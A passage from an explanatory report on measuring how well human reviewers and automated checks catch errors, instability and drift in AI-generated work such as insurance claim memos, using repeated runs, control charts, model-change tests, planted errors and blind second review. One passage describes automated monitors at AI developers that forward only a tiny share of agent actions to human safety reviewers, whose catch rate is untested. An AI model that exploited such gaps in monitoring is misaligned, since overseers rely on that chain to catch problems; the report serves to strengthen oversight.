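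These figures are consistent with AI code that was as good as the code people had written before, but also with worse code and less thorough review. The merge rate could stay the same if more changes were faulty and reviewers let more of the faulty ones through. According to the study, the merge rate reveals little about quality once review becomes lenient or automated.

Reverts are better evidence because they come after the code is in use, but they also depend on someone noticing a fault, tracing it to a particular change and deciding to undo that change instead of patching it. Each of these steps could become harder when fewer people have read the code. As with the falling catch rates in the earlier arithmetic, a fall in the share of faults that people trace could offset a rise in faults, leaving the number of reverts unchanged.

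Reviewers at this company still paid some attention. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Comment counts are also ambiguous, since a reviewer may write more because she is reading more carefully or because the code has more problems.

Wider studies of software projects don't agree on whether AI code gets less review:

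- In 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code.
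- In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without explicit review.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents with human developers. Teams merged the agents' pull requests faster on average, yet for four of the five they also wrote more comments.

### Funding applications

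*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two Portuguese programmes whose work resembles the insurer's. One received about 80,000 applications for reimbursement of energy-saving home improvements. GPT-4o extracted details from applicants' invoices and other documents, and the system compared these with the application form. It then marked each item as needing either no verification or a manual check.

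The team examined about 7,000 of these items from 200 applications and found that 88% were accurate. It judged that reviewers could skip manual validation for 76%. The second figure includes obviously wrong outputs, such as those with a misplaced digit, but these are harmless only if someone looks at them. The most dangerous mistake is missing a real discrepancy, because the output then indicates that no check is needed. The team reports that this was rare.

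This test had an independent answer for each item, so it gives a good idea of how accurate the software was. It doesn't show what share of the errors reviewers caught, because the team didn't track what reviewers did with the roughly 840 inaccurate items.

After the system was introduced, reviewers worked about 20% faster, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues take the fall in appeals as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but appeals would also fall if reviewers became more lenient, because people rarely appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. The later applications may also have been simpler.

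The other programme gave small companies money to expand abroad, and the model summarised their applications, which were more than 50 pages long. For 50 past applications, which reviewers had summarised without AI, the average similarity between the reviewers' summaries and the model's was 0.77 (1 is the closest match). For 11 new applications, where reviewers could use the model's summary, the average was 0.99.

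The reviewers may have kept the summaries because they were good. But nearly everything the model wrote went into the file, so if a second run had emphasised a different risk, the reviewer's summary would probably have emphasised it too. Marques and colleagues did not test this by running the model twice on the same application.

### What people report about their own checking

Asking staff how often they check AI output gives weak evidence, because people forget routine actions and have a reason to describe themselves as careful. Staff may also mean different things by checking. One handler may count a glance at the memo, while another counts only a comparison with the plumber's report.

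People can misjudge their own work even when they report it honestly. In the message pilots, many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians' reading and writing times did not change in one pilot, and physicians spent longer reading in another. Some experienced reviewers in the Portuguese home-improvement programme estimated that the AI saved them up to 40% of their time, about twice the average gain the team measured, although they may have gained more than average.

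A doctor's signature on a note is also a kind of self-report that they have reviewed it. The doctors in the 2016 study signed all 217 notes, including the 16 that still had blanks.

### From a record to a catch rate

Suppose the insurer's log shows that handlers edited 60 of 200 memos and approved the other 140 unchanged. Those numbers are compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%. The rate would be zero if the edits were all stylistic and the faulty memos were all among the 140, and 100% if the edits corrected every faulty memo.

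Now suppose that an expert checks the original drafts of the 60 edited memos against the files and finds that 15 had real errors, all of which the handlers corrected. She also rereads 50 of the approved memos, chosen at random, and finds errors in 3. At that rate, the 140 approved memos would contain about 8.4 faulty ones, so the estimated catch rate is

15 / (15 + 8.4) ≈ 64%

With only 50 approved memos in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the approved memos, so the expert would learn more by rereading additional ones than by studying the edits in more detail.

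The expert should also judge the case before she learns what the handler decided, or she may simply agree with it. But even if she is careful, she would count either burst pipe memo as correct, so the estimate covers only errors.

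## Tests of methods that detect instability without relying on a reader's attention

Software that ran the burst pipe file ten times and compared the recommendations would have a good chance of finding the conflict that an expert can't see by reading either memo alone. It would not depend on anyone paying attention. Other methods search for contradictions or check whether a model has changed. Planted errors and second reviews test the reviewers, and an office needs those results to interpret its own log.

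### Repeated runs compared by machine

Software sends the same file to the model several times, groups the outputs that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. One measure of spread is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of outputs in group i. Suppose that ten memos on the burst pipe split into seven that refuse payment, two that recommend full payment and one that recommends partial payment. Then

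H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. For ten memos, it ranges from zero if they all agree to 2.30 if they all differ.

The score does not reflect how much a difference matters. An even split between full payment and refusal scores only 0.69, although it would worry the insurer more than the 7–2–1 split. The score also depends on how the software groups the decisions. If it puts full and partial payment in one group, the 7–2–1 split becomes 7–3 and the score falls to 0.61. An insurer could avoid most of this by having the model enter its decision and the amount in fixed fields, which software can compare exactly. The reasoning is harder to compare, because automatic similarity scores match human judgement only roughly. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend,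 includes a simple measure of overlap between lists called the Jaccard index, which could be applied to the policy conditions a memo cites. If one memo cites conditions A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four conditions and score 0.5.

Researchers first used repeated runs mainly to find invented facts, on the theory that a model without the right answer will make up a different one each time. SelfCheckGPT (2023) compared a response with other samples from the same model, and Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to the same problem in 2024.

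*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether inconsistency across repeated runs predicts errors in agents. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. The questions required them to search for documents and combine facts from them. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs of a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

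Part of this gap exists because hard questions make models both less consistent and less accurate. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistent and correct on most questions.

Mehta also simulated a system that answers only when three runs agree. Treating any disagreement as a flag, the published figures imply these catch and false alarm rates for wrong answers:

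| Model | Right on a single run | All three runs agree | Right when all three agree | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 68% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 74% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 38% | 34% |

For Gemini, comparing conclusions was barely better than flagging answers at random. Comparing actions worked much better: Gemini's accuracy was 86.5% on questions where its actions were consistent and 41.2% where they were inconsistent. An office that uses agents may therefore learn more from comparing their actions than their conclusions.

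The false alarm rates, which look high, include every flag raised when the first answer was right. If a second run contradicts a correct answer, the output is still unstable, and an insurer that wants to know about run-to-run variation would want that flag. But a person would have to review 35% to 46% of the questions, which is a heavy workload.

This test misses wrong answers that the agent reaches consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same steps every time and got most runs wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so agreement between runs may be least useful for finding the errors of the most consistent models. The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because about 30% of these "wrong" answers on the hardest questions were correct but worded differently from the answer key.

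Taking a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early mistakes, such as a bad first search, that commit an agent to the wrong course. Asking the models how confident they were didn't help much either. On a subset of 100 questions, Mehta compared stated confidence with consistency using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing scores 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55 for three of the models, and consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74.

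Three runs cost between 3 and 15 cents per question, which is little compared with the cost of a claims handler's time. These runs used a temperature of 0.7, which encourages variation, so an office should test its model at the settings it actually uses.

### Contradiction search by a model

Software can check a memo for internal contradictions without a second run. It can give a model the memo and the claim file, ask it to quote every pair of statements that cannot both be true, and discard any pair whose quotations don't appear in the text. A person then reviews the remaining pairs.

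The available test used less specific instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two models peer-review the papers. Some edits changed a number in the abstract so that it conflicted with the results. Others reversed a claim, for example by stating that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper when the tables show that it rises. Each edit left the contradicting evidence in place, so a careful reader could have found the error.

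The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. An added instruction to cross-check numbers, claims and figures raised this to 22.2%. For an ordinary review, the rates varied greatly by type of error:

| Type of error | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
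| Contradictory number | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An invalid statistical claim might describe a result as significant while giving a p-value of 0.08. Pixtral caught most of these, possibly because the contradiction is within one sentence. To catch a contradictory number, a model has to connect statements that may be many pages apart. The models caught fewer errors overall when given the figures as well as the text, so attaching every photograph in the file may not help an insurer.

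Another model decided whether each review had identified an error, and in a human check of 63 of its decisions, 92% matched the human judgment. The larger limitation is that both reviewing models are open-weight systems much less capable than the best current models. A stronger model told to search only for contradictions might do much better. Alharbi also didn't give the altered papers to human reviewers, so the results can't show whether people would have caught more errors.

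The study reports no false alarm rate, which matters when contradictions are rare. Suppose one memo in a thousand contradicts itself, and a search catches 22% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 memos, it would find about 2 of the 10 contradictions and raise about 100 false alarms. The person checking the flags would face the same problem of rare targets as in the older experiments. Half of the text-only reviews in Alharbi's study described figures the models had never received, so the check on quotations seems necessary.

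Searching across memos is harder because there are so many pairs to compare. An insurer that produces 200 memos a day has 19,900 possible pairs each day, and about 1.25 billion after a year of 250 working days. Software would have to narrow these down, perhaps to claims with the same cause of damage and the same policy clause. It could catch the burst pipe memos only if it classified them as similar cases.

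### Reference sets and control charts

To detect drift in a system, an office needs to keep the inputs the same. It can run the same set of old files every week and count an outcome, such as referrals to a senior adjuster. A control chart then plots each week's count against two limits. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) describes the general method, which comes from manufacturing. The analyst first establishes how the process behaves when nothing is wrong, then sets the limits so that normal variation rarely crosses them.

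Take a reference set of 200 claims from which the insurer's model normally refers 20, or 10%. A p chart, the standard chart for proportions, usually puts its limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

20 ± 3 × √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 7.3 to 32.7

If the model drifts and starts referring one claim in twenty-five, the weekly count falls to about 8. That is still inside the limits, so the chart would often not flag a large change.

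These limits are too wide for a reference set. The standard formula assumes that each week brings a fresh sample of claims, but a reference set contains the same claims every time, and the model will treat most of them the same way. Suppose that it always refers 16 of the 200, never refers 176, and is equally likely to refer or not refer the other 8. The average is still 20, but only the 8 uncertain claims contribute to the variation:

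20 ± 3 × √(8 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8 to 24.2

A count of 8 is now far outside the limits. An office won't know in advance which claims are uncertain, but it can run the set 20 times at the start and calculate the limits from the spread of the results.

A smaller drift could take much longer to detect. If the model stops referring two of the 16 claims it always used to refer, the average falls to 18. The weekly count then has only a 3.5% chance of falling below 15.8, so the alarm would take 28 weeks on average. For small shifts like this, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) recommends charts that accumulate evidence. One of them, the CUSUM chart, keeps a running total. Each week, the office could add the shortfall from 20, subtract 1 to allow for normal variation, and reset the total to zero if it goes negative. An alarm set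 to sound when the total passes 5 would detect the same change in about six weeks.

Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this trade-off applies to any monitoring system that raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold.

Running 200 files a week would cost between $2 and $10 at the price of Mehta's agent runs, though long claim files could cost more. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (*GardenBench*, 2026) built a public reference set of about 100 everyday tasks and run it daily on models from seven companies for less than $50 in total. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to worsen within days, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. The timing suggests that the test detected a real change before users heard about it,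 but nine days is a short record. In a later two-week run, scores varied enough from day to day to change the ranking of the models, so a drop the size of July's could be normal variation.

A model may change even if its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May and eight times in June. The effect under study was strong in every May run and exactly zero in every June run. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That may be right, since the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name were the same, but eight exact zeros could also come from an unnoticed fault in the test software. Repeating a test can reveal that results have changed, but someone still has to find the cause.

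A reference set can also detect problems only in the kinds of cases it contains. If the set contains only burst-pipe claims and the model starts to mishandle flood claims, the chart will look normal. Similarly, Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the server faults that users complained about in 2025. A set can become outdated too, so an office should add new kinds of claims from time to time and recalculate the baseline.

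### Tests of whether a hosted model has changed

Other tests look for any change in a model's output, whether or not it affects the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten responses to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and the same number from a hosted service that claimed to offer it. Their test counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token or character. It then calculates

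(average match within the first set) + (average match within the second set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose pairs of 50-token responses match at an average of 30 positions within each set but only 26 between the sets. The result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 26) = 8. Software can check whether chance could produce a figure that large by shuffling the responses between the two sets many times and recalculating the figure each time. If the two services behave identically, the original figure should be similar to the recalculated ones.

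In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes with the false alarm rate set at 5%. The changes included adding hidden watermarks and storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, though the test was much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. In summer 2024, the researchers checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed.

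A user can detect drift by comparing a service's current output with its earlier output. Frequent checks get expensive, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a cheaper test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over ten requests.

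The team made small alterations to five open models and compared the test with two others. AUC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one:

| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The algebra questions and the one-token test have AUCs within the margin of error of each other, but their costs differ greatly. Model equality testing did worse here than in the paper that introduced it, probably because many of these alterations were tiny. The team then used the one-token test to monitor 189 live services every hour for more than four months. It found nine likely changes in 14 services from the provider Fireworks, or about two per service per year, and 11 likely changes in 71 services from another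 provider, Chutes.

The one-token test needs token probabilities, which most providers don't reveal. Only 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes a test that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally probable, because even a slight change to the model can make one of them clearly more likely. If a prompt used to produce either of two tokens and now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

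With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method scored an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best text-only test cost $67 to reach 0.88. In 23 days of monitoring, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 live services. A provider's public record confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected customers from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The team found suitable prompts for about 78% of the services it searched, all of them cheap. The method fails if a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

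All these tests would have missed some of the real incidents described earlier. The changes to Claude Code were in the software around the model, so a test sent directly to the model would not have detected them. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so ten independent requests would have had about an 8% chance of including a misrouted one, and one misrouted request in ten would hardly change an average. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the approach to agents by comparing how often they choose each tool, which is closer to what a user would notice than the reply to a single-letter prompt.

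The tests can also flag changes that don't matter. Among the Llama services, differences in test score explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between services on programming problems. An insurer could use a cheap change test as a trigger, running its reference set of claims whenever the test flags a change. It would still need to run the set on a schedule, because the test might miss a change that matters.

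### Planted errors in live work

The insurer uses planted errors to test its handlers, because a reference set tests only the model. It adds a known error to a sound memo, puts the memo in the normal queue and records whether the handler catches the error. Software must then stop the memo before anyone acts on it, whatever the handler decides.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe systems that airports already use to add stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require these systems. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no practice, and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many of the images. Some of the images look unrealistic, which the researchers warn could make the systems less effective.

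Planting test cases may improve detection as well as measure it, if it works like the bursts of frequent targets in the older search experiments. It could also increase false alarms, as those bursts did. The hospital study with planted mammograms shows that the method can work among skilled professionals and can reveal a miss rate that ordinary records would not.

Planting known errors in live AI output is so far mostly a proposal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend putting such errors, which they call canaries, into agents' work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They do not report a trial. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines AI developers whose automated monitors check what agents do and pass less than 0.01% of it to dedicated human safety reviewers. It reports that nobody has run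 or published a comparable test of those reviewers, and proposes measuring how reliably the whole chain catches problems, since reviewers can't catch what the monitors don't send them. For the same reason, an insurer whose software releases most memos without review should plant some errors before the software decides which memos to release.

The measured catch rate allows an office to correct its log:

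true error rate = recorded error rate ÷ catch rate

If handlers record errors in 1% of memos and catch 25% of planted errors, the true error rate is about 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 4%. In the earlier example, the logged error rate stayed the same because errors doubled while the catch rate halved. This calculation would have shown the increase.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If the insurer plants 40 and handlers catch 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%, which puts the error rate between 2.5% and 7%. If handlers catch 100 out of 400, the range for the error rate narrows to 3.4% to 4.8%. At two planted errors a day among 200 memos, planting 40 would take 20 working days and planting 400 would take 200 days. Results for individual handlers would be even less certain. With ten handlers, each would see about four planted errors in 20 days, and a handler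 who normally catches a quarter of them would have a 32% chance of missing all four.

The correction also assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose the insurer plants only slips in numbers, which people in the emissions study caught 82% of the time, while its real errors are misapplied rules, which they caught 31% of the time. If the recorded rate were 1%, the correction would give an estimate of 1.2%, when the true rate would be 3.2%. Reusing the model's real mistakes, with the names and dates changed, would be more realistic than inventing them. But the office knows only about the mistakes somebody found, so even these may be easier to catch than average.

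Planting too many errors would also distort the result, because people catch more faults when faults are common. The insurer might measure a good catch rate during a month of heavy planting and then see it fall once the planting stops.

Handlers may also resent being tested. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A handler who knows about the planted errors might assume that any strange memo is a test and that someone will remove it anyway. Telling staff that the errors exist and reporting results only for the whole team might reduce the resentment. It wouldn't stop handlers from assuming that a real error is a test, so they would need to treat every flag as real until the software identified it as planted.

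Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention, such as shorter review times with no change in approvals. This takes less work than planting errors but may detect little, since people in the emissions study spent as long on wrong judgements as on right ones.

An office could also plant instability by sending a handler a memo that recommends payment, then a week later one on the same facts that recommends refusal, and recording whether she notices. A few hundred such pairs would provide a measured detection rate to replace the 50% assumed in the earlier arithmetic.

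### Blind second review of a random sample

Planted errors only show how reviewers handle the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. To study the faults the model actually produces, an office can have a second person review a random sample of memos without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample must include memos the first reviewer approved.

If the two reviewers work independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose that in 500 memos the first reviewer finds 12 with errors and the second finds 15, including 9 that the first also found. The first caught 9 of the second's 15, so her catch rate is about 60%. The estimated total is

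12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20

Together they found 18 faulty memos, so both probably missed about 2 others. At 20 memos a day, the second review would take 25 working days, which makes this one of the more time-consuming methods.

The estimate is usually too optimistic because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose two reviewers each catch 82% of slips in numbers and 31% of misapplied rules, and the two kinds of error are equally common. Each reviewer then catches 56.5% of all errors. But the errors the second reviewer finds are mostly the easy ones, so the first will have caught 68% of the errors the second finds. The office would therefore overestimate its catch rate by more than 11 percentage points. Estimating the rate separately for each type of error would help if the sample contained enough of each.

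Both reviewers may also miss an error because the same persuasive memo misled them. To avoid this, the second reviewer could decide the claim from the file alone and read the memo afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that ordinary reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Deciding from the file takes longer than checking a finished memo, so an office might do it for only a small part of the sample.

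Blind review doesn't detect run-to-run variation if both people read the same memo. Giving the second reviewer a memo from a fresh run would fix that, but a difference between their decisions could then come from the model or from the people, so software would have to compare the memos as well. If the memos agree and the reviewers don't, the difference comes from the people, which is the kind of inconsistency a noise audit measures.

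### Which method detects what

| Method | Run-to-run variation | Contradiction | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs compared by machine | Yes, at the cost of extra runs | Between runs on the same file | Only if the office repeats the comparison over time |
| Contradiction search by a model | Only if it receives several runs | Yes, but it missed most errors in the test by Alharbi | No |
| Reference set with a control chart | Only for files in the set, if run repeatedly | Only if software also compares the outputs | Yes, for the kinds of cases in the set |
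| Test of whether a model has changed | No | No | Yes, including harmless changes, but not changes in other software |
| Planted errors | Only with planted pairs of memos | Measures how often reviewers notice it | Corrects the recorded error rate |
| Blind second review | Only with a memo from a fresh run | Finds some that the first reviewer missed | Shows changes in the error rate if repeated |

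People still have to judge whether a difference matters. Software can report that seven memos refuse the burst pipe claim and three recommend some payment, but it can't decide what "gradual wear" should mean in the insurer's policy. A control chart can't show whether a fall in referrals is a fault or an improvement. A senior adjuster could read a few of the claims that the model no longer refers and decide whether they needed her review. This would use her attention better than relying on her to notice, among hundreds of sound memos, that fewer claims are reaching her.
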